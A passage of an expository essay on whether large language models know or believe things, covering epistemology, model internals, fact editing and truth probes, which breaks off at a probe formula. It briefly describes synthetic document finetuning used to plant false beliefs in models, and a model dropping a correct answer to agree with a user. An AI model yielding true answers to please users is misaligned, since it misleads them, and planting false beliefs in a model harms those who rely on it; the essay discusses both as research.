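# Do large language models know things, or only apply concepts, and what follows for giving them responsibility

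## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer system that learns to predict text from a vast body of writing and is then trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. In 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of 10,000 AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The result was still disputed when Beisbart described it in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the same time, models from several companies fail when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, an easy question from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026).

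Some people conclude from this that a system which gets so many hard answers right must know a great deal. Others accept that the answers are right but deny that the model knows things. They think it has a statistical skill with words and concepts, which fails once the questions stop resembling the ones it learned from. The disagreement matters more now that people give models work that nobody checks line by line. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, opens with the point that whether a model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning determines what people can trust it to do and how closely they need to supervise it.

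### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. At the start of training the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Developers train the network by running text through it, not by writing in rules of grammar or facts about chemistry. As they do, an algorithm repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the prediction error.

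The error is one of prediction. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", to take an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*. For any run of tokens the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

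After "To be or not to", a good model gives most of the probability to "be". The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If that token is "be", the loss is about 0.1 when the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when the model gave it 0.01, in which case the weights need a larger change.

The network outputs a list of probabilities, not a sentence. A separate procedure uses the list to pick one token, either the most likely one or a random draw that favours likely ones, then adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Repeating this many times produces a paragraph. The random draw is one reason why the same model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly another.

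Nearly all current models share a design called the transformer. Each token begins as a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears, and at every layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026), attention lets the vector for "it" include information from "class". Their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also explains how a text predictor becomes something like ChatGPT. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on a huge corpus, often trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, posttraining, developers train the model further on sample conversations, and then on human rankings of its answers, so that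 helpful, honest and harmless replies become more likely. Some developers also train "reasoning" models, which produce a long stretch of working before the answer. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that the extra working improves results on tasks that involve logic.

An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps with tools such as file editors, browsers or code execution. The model itself produces only text. Software around it finds commands in that text, carries them out and adds the results to the model's next input. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that crashes. The model writes a command to open the file, and the software adds the file's contents to the input. The model then writes an edit and a command to run the program again. If the program still crashes, the new error message becomes part of the input for another attempt. The loop ends when the model writes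 a final report or the software stops it. Because each step starts from the record of the earlier ones, an early mistake stays in the text that shapes later steps unless an outside result, such as the error message, exposes it and the agent corrects it.

### Four things that "knowing" can mean

The disagreement comes partly from the word "know". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* distinguishes propositional knowledge, such as knowing that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as make a pie or play the piano. The two seem different, since someone could memorise a cookery book and still make a bad pie. Philosophers have debated whether they really are different since Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* was published in 1949.

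Understanding requires more than either. A baker who understands pastry can explain why warm butter ruins it, and can work out what to change on a hot day when the recipe doesn't help. There is no agreed definition of understanding, but Keller and Eisenmann take up one from Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer that fits the baker well, which is causal knowledge about concepts and how they relate to one another. They also describe a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues in which a model may understand in the sense of doing well across a range of tasks, but not in the sense of having a satisfactory inner picture of how things work. Two people using different standards could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it understands.

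Statistical competence is skill at producing fitting text from learned regularities. For example, a singer who has performed Latin masses for thirty years without studying the language can supply the next word when the choir stops mid-line, and she notices when a printed score has a wrong one. She has statistical competence whether or not she also knows some Latin. The term is useful for describing models because it likewise leaves open whether they know things. Sceptics need a separate argument to show that a statistical skill is not knowledge, but they often infer this directly from the skill being statistical.

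In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credited large language models with "instrumental knowledge", which consists of abilities to do linguistic and other tasks. They suggested that this may be a new kind of knowledge and contrasted it with the "worldly" knowledge that people ordinarily have. In their account, how close a model comes to worldly knowledge depends on how far its abilities draw on world models, which are internal representations of how things in some part of the world are arranged and affect one another. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson objected, among other things, that this proposal treats language models as agents, in the philosophical sense of beings that act and know on their own account, when they are only models. They can naturally be read as comparing a language model to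 something like a weather model. A forecaster who uses a weather model may know that rain is coming, but nobody thinks the model knows it.

### The sceptical argument

Doubts about whether models know anything often appear alongside doubts about trusting them with serious work, but writers do not always explain how the two are connected. The following argument is a reconstruction of that connection.

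1. Knowing something requires a true belief held for good reason.
2. Language models have only statistical competence.
3. That competence fails when the context changes.
4. In long tasks, failures build on one another.
5. So people should not give language models responsibility for consequential tasks.

Nearly everyone can agree that models have statistical competence, so the dispute over premise 2 is about the word "only". The usual argument for "only" appeals to the training objective. Keller and Eisenmann quote the ethicist David Leslie, who says that models stitch strings of symbols together according to how likely they are to occur together, and concludes that models lack semantics. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple objective can produce complicated machinery. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and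 form social bonds. Millière and Buckner call the sceptic's inference the "redescription fallacy" because the sceptic mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and overlooks the other objectives that posttraining adds. This reply seems right, but it only removes one reason for believing premise 2. To find out what a trained model has besides statistical competence, researchers have to study the trained model.

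Millière and Buckner attribute to the sophisticated sceptic a more precise version of the claim that the competence fails when the context changes. The sceptic holds that models mostly succeed at interpolation, which is handling cases that resemble the training examples, but cannot be relied on for extrapolation, which is handling cases that do not. As evidence, the sceptic points out that a small change in the wording or structure of a task can make performance collapse. But such a collapse can have more than one explanation. In an old test of whether children can track other people's beliefs, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 (a model from 2022) often answered as if the bag were opaque. Ullman took failures like this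 as evidence that models probably cannot represent beliefs. But Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors went away when another group spelled out in the question what transparency implies. Those errors seem to have come from a gap in what the model had learned about bags. The model still failed under changed conditions, which matters to a user whatever the cause, but the failure supports a narrower conclusion than the one Ullman drew.

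Line 5 follows from the other four only with a further assumption about what qualifies someone, or something, to carry responsibility. The assumption could be that whoever answers for a task has to know what they are doing. In that case the argument depends mostly on premises 1 and 2, and a model that never made a mistake would still be disqualified. If the requirement is dependability instead, the argument depends on premises 3 and 4, and it hardly matters what philosophers decide about knowledge. Sceptical writing often switches between the two assumptions, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would change a sceptic's mind.

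Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) defend the sceptical outlook in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, and they come close to asserting every claim in the argument except the one about long tasks. They hold that models complete patterns and form no beliefs, that their reasoning is brittle when conditions shift, and that in high-stakes settings responsibility "cannot be meaningfully delegated" to them. They are also unusually clear about which assumption they rely on, since they say the problem persists even when the systems are factually accurate. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, are concerned that automated and critical work needs a model that succeeds every time, and they do not tie this to whether it knows anything.

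On the other side, the writer Andy Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that today's models really think and understand, but does not claim that they are conscious or can do all the thinking people can. Masley also argues that the dispute is about more than words, because people who deny that models think go on to infer that models will never discover anything new, or will always go wrong on cases they have not seen before.

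Much recent writing takes a position between these two. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything". It argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) calls the warning from Quattrociocchi and colleagues sound but says they based it on the wrong comparison. They compare a human being, including their biological, social and institutional setting, with a machine reduced to its text generator, so much of the gap they find was already in their premises.

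That objection has some force for agents in particular. An agent that can run a program and read the error message has at least one way to find out that it was wrong, which a bare text generator lacks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that search, tools and external memory are partial remedies that can reduce errors, but they argue that these also make the output more persuasive without giving the system beliefs or understanding. They may be right about beliefs. But premises 3 and 4 are about failure, and we can measure whether a tool catches an agent's mistakes without settling what the agent believes.

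One can accept some of these premises and reject others. Some philosophers would reject the demand for good reasons in premise 1, because they think a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Someone might hold that models know a great deal and still refuse them responsibility, just as a hospital doesn't let a first-year medical student operate, however well she knows anatomy. Someone else might agree that a model knows nothing and still rely on it for a narrow job where it has a good record. Premises about how often a model fails in an unfamiliar setting, or how often an agent recovers from its own mistakes, may also stop being true when a new model comes out, but what counts as knowledge does not depend on the model.

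## What it takes to know something, and whether a model's correct answer qualifies

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of France and it correctly answers "Paris". According to the first premise of the sceptical argument, knowing something requires a true belief held for good reason, so a correct answer isn't enough. Philosophers disagree about that requirement, and the alternatives they have proposed differ on whether the model knows that Paris is the capital.

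### True belief held for good reason

The requirement comes from the traditional analysis of propositional knowledge, and Plato's *Theaetetus* already discusses a version of it. A person S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. S is justified in believing that p.

Nobody can know that the capital of France is Lyon, because it isn't. Someone who believes the capital is Paris because of a dream has a true belief but no justification for it.

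The model's answer is true, and I will assume for now that a model believes what it is disposed to answer, though whether it can believe anything is disputed. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that models also have justification. They compare a model's disposition to continue a text in a certain way with a speaker's ear for grammar. Most speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to explain why, and their reaction counts as evidence even though it is only a disposition trained by long exposure to the language. A model's inclination to write "Paris" also comes from long exposure to text, so perhaps it is evidence for the model that Paris is the capital. They suggest that this inclination may even be a kind of perception that people lack, so that the model "does look to see what the capital of Mongolia is". They also admit that the two kinds of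 training differ in ways that might matter, and that the model's inclination may be evidence only in an extended sense.

Grammar seems to differ from geography in a way that matters here. What is grammatical in a language depends on what its speakers accept, so their trained ear can hardly be systematically wrong, whereas where a country's government sits does not depend in this way on what people write about it. Memory is probably a better comparison. Most people who know the capital of France cannot remember learning it and, if asked for reasons, could say little more than that they are sure. Their belief seems justified mainly because their memory for facts like this is good. If knowing something required being able to give reasons for it, these people would not know the capital, and neither would the model.

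In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper showing that someone can meet all three conditions and still not know. In a later example from Roderick Chisholm, a man looks into a field, sees what looks like a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is looking at a dog, but there is a sheep elsewhere in the field that he cannot see. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but it is true by luck.

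Such cases can arise naturally with models. In 2019 the government of Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan, and in 2022 it changed the name back. A model whose training text ends in 2018 will answer "Astana" if asked today for the capital of Kazakhstan. The answer is true and the evidence behind it was excellent, but the model is right only because the government restored the old name.

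Gettier's cases show that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge. A sceptic about language models can accept this and still hold premise 1, because the premise states only one requirement for knowledge and the cases suggest there are others. A case of knowledge without good reasons would undermine the premise, and reliabilists think such cases are common.

### A process that usually gets things right

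Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, does not require the believer to have reasons. In its simplest form, a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief came from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A two-year-old who sees a dog in the garden knows the dog is there, although she could not defend the accuracy of her eyesight.

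By this standard, if the model believes its answer, it knows that Paris is the capital, because the process behind the answer is usually right about the capitals of large countries. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, agrees that models come close to this sort of justification, since they reliably pass on information that people have already established. Hila still doesn't count this as knowledge, because in Hila's view only believers with access to well-grounded reasons can know something.

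How reliable the model is depends on how one describes the process behind its answer. The process that produced "Paris" could be described as answering questions about famous capitals, answering factual questions, or predicting the next token. The model is nearly always right about famous capitals and less often right about facts in general, and next-token prediction also produced all of its false statements. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It arises for people too, since someone may see very well in daylight and poorly at dusk, but everyone knows roughly which conditions matter for eyesight. People agree much less about how to divide up what happens inside a language model.

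Some correct answers fail the test on any sensible description. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, mentions a model that generates a plausible citation purely from the pattern of such texts. Suppose a lawyer asks such a model for a precedent, and it names a case, a court and a year. The case exists, but half of the other cases the model has offered do not. A reliabilist would deny that the model knew about this case, although it gave the answer as confidently as it would answer "Paris". *The Polite Liar* (2025) draws a similar contrast between a model's statement that the capital of France is Paris and its statement that "Your package arrives Tuesday", made without access to any tracking data. If reliabilism is correct, a model can know some of the things it gets right and not others. We therefore cannot dismiss all of its answers because of how the system works in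 general, or infer from "Paris" that it knows everything else it gets right.

Laurence BonJour raised an objection to reliabilism that fits language models fairly well. He imagined a man called Norman who is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he has this power, or that anybody could have it. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour denies that Norman knows this, since from Norman's point of view the belief is no better than a hunch. A sceptic can say that a language model is in the same position with Paris. The comparison isn't exact, because a current model's training text contains a great deal about how accurate language models are and what they get wrong. Whether a model can use any of that to tell its good answers from its bad ones is an empirical question.

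### An answer that could not easily have been wrong

The man who saw the dog would have believed there was a sheep in the field even if the real sheep had wandered off. Robert Nozick built his account, published in 1981, on this kind of observation. For Nozick, S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. if p were false, S would not believe that p;
4. if p were true in slightly different circumstances, S would still believe that p.

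Nozick adds that S must use the same method of forming the belief throughout.

One test of whether the model knows that Paris is the capital of France is whether it would stop answering "Paris" if that were false. If France had moved its government to Lyon in 1950, the training data would have said so, and the model would now answer "Lyon". If France had moved it last week, a model working only from its training would still answer "Paris". Philosophers usually judge such conditionals by keeping the past as it actually was for as long as possible. This favours the recent move, so the model fails the test. But a sailor who has been alone at sea for a month without a radio would fail too, and it seems wrong to say she no longer knows the capital of France.

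Even if Nozick's test is too strict, it shows a real limitation of models that work from text alone. As Reynolds explains, such a model inherits the corrections people made to their texts before training, but no change in the world after training can affect its output. If the government had moved last week, an agent that used a search tool to check the news before answering would find out. Reynolds therefore assesses a model together with its tools, records and human reviewers, not the model alone. In Reynolds's example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support if it comes from a calibrated laboratory test with logs and checks, but weak support if a model wrote it because numbers like that are common in lab reports. Reynolds is not applying Nozick's conditions, and says that "truth-tracking" has a more modest meaning in this framework. Under Nozick's conditions,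 though, two copies of the same network could differ in whether they know the capital of France, because only one of them can search the web.

Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, among others, have defended a weaker condition called safety. A belief is safe if, in nearly all the situations that could easily have come about, the believer would form a true belief when forming it in the same way. The sailor's belief is safe because the French government was never close to moving. The model's answer about France looks safe too. The user could easily have asked "Which city is France's capital?" or put the question in Spanish, and the random draw that picks each token could have gone differently, but the answer would almost certainly still have been Paris. The 2018 model's answer about Kazakhstan is not safe, because the government could easily have kept the new name.

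We can also use safety to judge answers that depend on how a question is phrased. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul describe asking GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It gave the answer they considered correct, the ball on the box, every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it gave the opposite answer in eight runs out of ten. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the two phrases were, given which words tend to occur together. That method would work for common phrases and get worse for rare ones.

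The belief was not safe, even though ten right answers out of ten suggest a reliable process. The user could just as easily have said "sphere", and then the answer would probably have been wrong. Someone with little English might know how balls behave and still fail the second question because they don't know the word "cube". That explanation is hard to believe for GPT-4, which could surely have told anyone that a ball is a sphere. The model dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show what current models get wrong, but it does illustrate why a tester who wants to find out whether a model knows something has to vary the question and not just repeat it.

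### Being right and seeing why

Sosa also distinguishes two grades of knowledge, animal and reflective. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which may hit the target, may show skill, and may hit the target because of the skill. If one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back, the shot is skilful and hits the target, but not because of the skill. Sosa calls a shot that succeeds through skill "apt". Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because the believer is competent. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to have an apt view of that competence, and so some grasp of why the first belief can be trusted.

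The answer "Astana" is like the arrow that one gust blew off course and another blew back, while "Paris" is more like an ordinary good shot. If the model has beliefs, "Paris" is plausibly true because of a competence the model acquired in training, which would make it animal knowledge.

Reflective knowledge is harder to judge. If a user asks the model how it can be sure of its answer, it will reply that this is an uncontroversial fact found in every reference work. That is an appropriate reply, but it shows reflective knowledge only if it comes from some competence at assessing answers. It would not show reflective knowledge if the model gave equally good explanations for answers that were wrong, or right for other reasons.

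Experiments in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) give some reason to worry about this. Language models had to improve the performance of real systems and explain what they were doing. One task was compiler optimisation (adjusting how a program is turned into machine instructions), and the other was tuning the settings that govern how a machine-learning system trains. In one domain, the real causes were hard to observe, and the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the other, the causes were visible, and the explanations were right more often than the actions succeeded, by 30 points, so the models often identified the problem correctly and then failed to fix it. The explanations were coherent in both domains. The sizes of these gaps are very uncertain, because there were only two domains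 and the confidence interval for the total swing between them runs from 33 to 91 points. But it seems clear that a fluent account of why one is right is weak evidence of reflective knowledge, at least on technical tasks like these.

Most sceptics who say that models know nothing seem to mean something like reflective knowledge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that models do not weigh evidence, monitor their own errors or have anything at stake in being right. Hila's conditions for reflective knowledge differ from Sosa's. Under them, a rational agent must understand the basis on which a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently assess how reliable its sources are. The agent also has a duty to apply both standards within its field of competence. A toddler who believes there is a dog in the garden meets none of these conditions.

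If Sosa is right that there are two grades of knowledge, premise 1 is true of reflective knowledge and false of animal knowledge, and the sceptic needs to explain why only reflective knowledge should count. Hila's explanation concerns the people who use models. People who accept reliable answers without understanding them end up with less justification for their own beliefs, and if enough of them do so, society produces less reflective knowledge. That may be a good reason to use models carefully, but it doesn't show that a model fails to know the capital of France.

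### Knowledge without a list of conditions

All of these accounts define knowledge as true belief plus something else. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that this approach was a mistake. He treats knowledge as a basic mental state, which a person can be in only if what they know is true, and he explains belief in terms of knowledge. Roughly, to believe something is to treat it as if one knew it.

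So there is no checklist for deciding whether the answer "Paris" counts as knowledge. But we can still ask whether knowledge explains someone's behavior better than true belief does. In Williamson's example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house, at great risk, because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had only had a true belief that the diamond was in the house, for instance because someone had wrongly told him it was under the bed, he might have given up after looking there. Knowledge tends to survive setbacks that would destroy a belief that was true only by luck.

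So one might test a model by pushing back. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then apologises and agrees when the user insists that it is Sydney. The model gave up a true answer under slight pressure, which suggests that it didn't know. But developers train models on human rankings of their replies, and people like to be agreed with, so the model might have known the answer and given in anyway. The conversation alone can't settle which happened. Williamson also counts knowledge as a mental state, so his account doesn't help against someone who denies that models have mental states.

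Azzouni (2020) argues that the strict conditions philosophers place on knowers hold only in special cases, and that we can equally well attribute knowledge to small children, simple animals and machines. If he is right, premise 1 applies only in those special cases.

### Definitions written for language models

Researchers who test models often say that a model "knows" a fact if it fills in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that any philosopher would require much more. A model might complete that sentence with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Fierro and colleagues turned five definitions from the philosophical literature into conditions that one could in principle test on a model. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate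 their agreement with the original definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, 1 and 2 count as disagreeing, and 4 and 5 as agreeing.

| Definition | What it requires of a model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | It has high confidence in a true statement and in everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
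| Justified true belief | It has high confidence in a true statement, and there is some rationale for the answer | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic knowledge | The statement is in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | It believes a true statement, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction | It probably knows the statement and the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

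Some of these translations are loose. The one for justified true belief lets someone work out the rationale after the fact, so a model could qualify even if the rationale had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Fierro and colleagues credit this definition to Nozick, whose best-known account concerns what S would believe if p were false. Their "knowledge bank" reading of Williamson has little to do with his view that knowledge is a basic state of mind, so the philosophers' overwhelming rejection of the knowledge bank is weak evidence of what they think of Williamson.

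To show how much the choice of definition matters, they asked a small open model, Llama-3-8B, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered that they are and that they have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the true-belief definition the model did not know that they are. When asked to explain step by step, it defined mammals, listed the features platypuses share with them, and noted that platypuses are an exception in some respects, which was enough for justified true belief. It also passed the prediction test, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is true most of the time.

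The strict verdict here seems unfair to the model. Many biologists would say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals typically don't, even though they know that platypuses do. The true-belief definition also requires the model to believe everything that follows logically from what it knows, which no human does. Testing a fact together with its near consequences is still useful. For the capital of France, a tester could ask where the French president's official residence is, or which capital city lies on the Seine.

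The survey also asked whether current language models know anything. Of the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. Asked whether language models could know things in theory, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes, compared with 21% and 55% of the computer scientists. Few people in either group denied that non-human entities can know things, though that question was broad enough to include animals.

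These percentages come from 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, so the 11% of philosophers who said yes amounts to about six people. The respondents answered in 2024 or earlier, about much weaker models than today's. The most informative result may be that opposition among philosophers fell from 54% to 33% when the question changed from what models know to what they could know. Many of the doubters therefore seem to have been judging the models of the time, not ruling out that any language model could know things. Fierro and colleagues caution that their wording may have affected some ratings. For example, they used the word "useful" to describe the prediction definition, which might have put people off.

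### Knowledge as an ability or an inner structure

Other writers define knowledge by what a model can do, or how it does it. Yildirim and Paul say a model has instrumental knowledge of the fact about balls and boxes if it can work it out spontaneously when asked in ordinary language and can also handle a wide range of other tasks. They trace these abilities to what they call task structure. Text on the internet is full of unlabelled tasks. For example, "TL;DR" signals a summary, and a model that learns this will predict the next words better. Yildirim and Paul think a system could have a good deal of instrumental knowledge with little or no grasp of the physical world. Their example is machine translation, where it may be enough to learn how words and phrases correspond between languages.

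They require more for worldly knowledge. A subject has worldly knowledge that p only if p is about things and processes in the real world and the subject uses a world model to grasp it. They say this is the kind of knowledge philosophers have been trying to analyse.

The model that answers "Paris" has instrumental knowledge almost by definition, but this does not answer the sceptic, who already accepts that models have impressive abilities. Calling those abilities instrumental knowledge does not show that they meet the conditions in premise 1. The idea of worldly knowledge is a better reply, because the two sides can investigate whether the model relies on an inner representation that preserves the structure of the thing it represents. Experimenters have had some success finding such representations in small domains such as board games.

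It is less clear what worldly knowledge of a capital city would be. Many people know that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso but have no picture of either beyond a city in an African country. Either that thin representation is enough for worldly knowledge, in which case a language model might well have it too, or much of what people learn in geography lessons isn't worldly knowledge. Yildirim and Paul allow for degrees, pointing out that a coarse mental simulation is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, while predicting its exact path takes a much finer one. By the same reasoning, a question about capitals might need hardly any world model, while a question about balancing one solid on another might need a detailed one.

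Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which normally refers to what people and animals learn about the effects of their own actions, such as a rat's discovery that pressing a lever brings food. They contrast this with someone who watches coloured lights appear on a wall in the order green, yellow, red. This person can soon predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside the window produces the sequence, or what would change it.

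Goddu and colleagues are right that someone who only watches the wall doesn't understand the lights. But a language model's training text includes many reports of people changing things and seeing what happened, and an agent can edit a program, run it and see whether it still crashes. This probably wouldn't persuade Goddu and colleagues, because they hold that models perform only our tasks, never their own. That is a claim about whether models have aims, and the example of the lights doesn't support it, because the person watching the wall has aims and still doesn't understand the lights.

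Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks at inner structure and argues that language models can have "tacit knowledge" in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies was looking for something between two extremes. At one extreme, a system has a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" stored in a database and looks it up. At the other, its behaviour merely fits a rule. If a program correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs, its behaviour may fit a rule about ears and also a rule about pupils, and may come from neither. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when nobody wrote the rule into it, but something inside it causes the behaviour that fits the rule. Davies set three constraints:

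1. Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
2. Causal systematicity: when several inputs have the same meaning in common, a single mechanism takes the system from all of them to the output.
3. Syntactic structure: those inputs share some property inside the system that sends them all to that mechanism.

A network that had memorised "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital city is Paris" as unrelated strings would break the second constraint, even if all its answers were correct.

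Davies thought neural networks would violate the third constraint. They represent a word as a pattern of activity that varies with the context, so the patterns for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee" might share no exact property. Budding replies that an identical property isn't necessary. Language models represent words with similar meanings by vectors that lie close together, and this seems to be enough for the models to process similar inputs in similar ways. This relaxes Davies's definition, but the relaxed version still serves the purpose he intended for the constraint.

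Budding's evidence for a shared mechanism comes from a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts inside the language model GPT-J. They first disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave a landmark's correct location, then restored that activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They then altered the weights there so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The new answer usually appeared for reworded questions too, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. After a similar edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model's output described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. If the model had stored each sentence separately, changing one should not have changed the others.

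Some edits failed to spread, and some affected facts they shouldn't have. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. The evidence comes from one early model, and Budding describes it as preliminary.

If a model has tacit knowledge, then one kind of sceptic is wrong to think that it only matches strings of words to other strings. Tacit knowledge would also help to explain why some of its answers are safe. If a single mechanism handles every question about the capital of France, the wording of the question shouldn't make much difference. GPT-4's trouble with spheres and cubes is what we would expect if no such mechanism had formed for those questions.

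But tacit knowledge differs from the knowledge in premise 1, because Davies's three constraints don't require what the system has stored to be true, or the system to have any justification for it. After the edit, GPT-J met those constraints for the Eiffel Tower being in Rome about as well as it had met them for Paris, yet nobody can know that the tower is in Rome, because it isn't there. Budding recognises this limit and leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to knowledge in a stronger sense. A reliabilist could point to the training to supply what is missing. Most of what people write about capitals and landmarks is accurate, so training usually stores truths. A sceptic who insists on good reasons would reply that an accurate training process may give us a reason to trust the answer, but the model must still have its own reason for believing it.

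## Whether language models have beliefs

Accurate training cannot give a model knowledge if the model believes nothing. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that language models have only statistical competence, often amounts to the claim that they produce skilful answers without having beliefs. Asking a model whether it has beliefs won't settle the question, because a system that only produced fitting text would also answer "Yes, I believe that Paris is the capital of France". But researchers can read every number inside a network, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a person.

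### How a model holds a fact

A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, are different each time. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, connect this to a distinction between two kinds of belief. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia still believes it while asleep, and philosophers call such a belief dispositional. When a quiz question brings it to mind, it becomes occurrent. In a model, anything like a dispositional belief would have to be in the weights, and anything like an occurrent one in the activations.

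Nobody can find a sentence about Canberra in a model's weights, and experiments such as the Eiffel Tower edits have not settled where a model stores a fact. There is better evidence about how models retrieve facts. In 2025, in work that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps between prompt and answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a representation of Texas became active first, and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had apparently combined two stored facts rather than just recalling that "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together. The researchers also found that the same internal features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese.

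Researchers can also put a new fact into a model. In synthetic document finetuning, they have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a false claim for granted, then train the target model on them. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), this works best when the documents agree with one another and state the false claim directly. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the new belief on some tests.

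This should worry anyone who hopes models believe things for good reasons. Agreement among many sources is a good reason to believe something if the sources are independent, but these were all produced by the same process. A careful reader would at least have trusted a medical journal more than a stranger's blog.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models given false claims only in the prompt with 25 models that had each been trained on 10,000 documents about one false claim. The models given the claims only in the prompt gave them up more easily when a user pushed back over several turns, even after extra training to treat the prompt's claims as true.

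For a time, models also had trouble retrieving a stored fact in both directions. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the "reversal curse" in 2023. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. It could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Goldstein and Levinstein count the curse among the evidence against their own view. But models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the trouble lay in retrieving it from the weights. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training models on text in reversed order. People have similar gaps. A student of German may know at once that "Eichhörnchen" means squirrel but be unable to recall the German word for squirrel.

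### What a probe can read

The usual tool for finding out what a model's activations contain is a probe, which is a small classifier separate from the model. To build a truth probe, researchers run many true and false sentences through the model and record the activations at some layer, often those for the last token. They then train the probe to tell the recordings of true sentences from the recordings of false ones, and test it on recordings it has not seen. In a common form, it calculates

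P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

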